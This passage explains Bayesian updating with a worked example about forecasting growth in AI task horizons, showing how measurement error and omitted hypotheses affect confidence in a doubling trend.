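After six months the three possibilities predict growth of 1.5, 0.75 and 0 doublings. To update, she multiplies each probability by

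exp(−d²/2e²)

where d is the distance in doublings between the measurement and the prediction, and e is the typical error of the measurement. She then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. With an error of one doubling, a measurement exactly on the trend multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 0.75 and 0.32.

| Measurement after six months | Typical error | Trend holds | Rate halves | Growth stops |
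|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before measuring) | – | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Exactly on trend | 1 doubling | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Exactly on trend | ½ doubling | 91% | 8% | under 1% |
| Exactly on trend | ¼ doubling | 99.7% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| No growth at all | 1 doubling | 48% | 32% | 21% |
| No growth at all | ½ doubling | 5% | 38% | 58% |

METR's historical figure for the error is about one doubling. With an error that large, half a year of results that match the trend exactly raises confidence in it by only nine percentage points, and half a year without any measured growth still leaves the trend as the most likely explanation. The inflection point of an S-curve is hard to see for the same reason. Halving the error would make the results much more informative. Waiting a full year with the old error would have the same effect, because the predictions would be twice as far apart. Testing four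 models instead of one would help less, because they share some errors.

The example also shows that leaving out a possibility can make a forecaster overconfident. Suppose the horizon grows by three doublings in the six months, twice as many as the trend predicts, and the error is one doubling. A forecaster who considered only these three possibilities would become 93% confident that the old trend was holding. If she had initially moved ten percentage points from the old trend to growth at twice the trend's pace, she would now give the faster pace a 32% chance and the old trend 62%.
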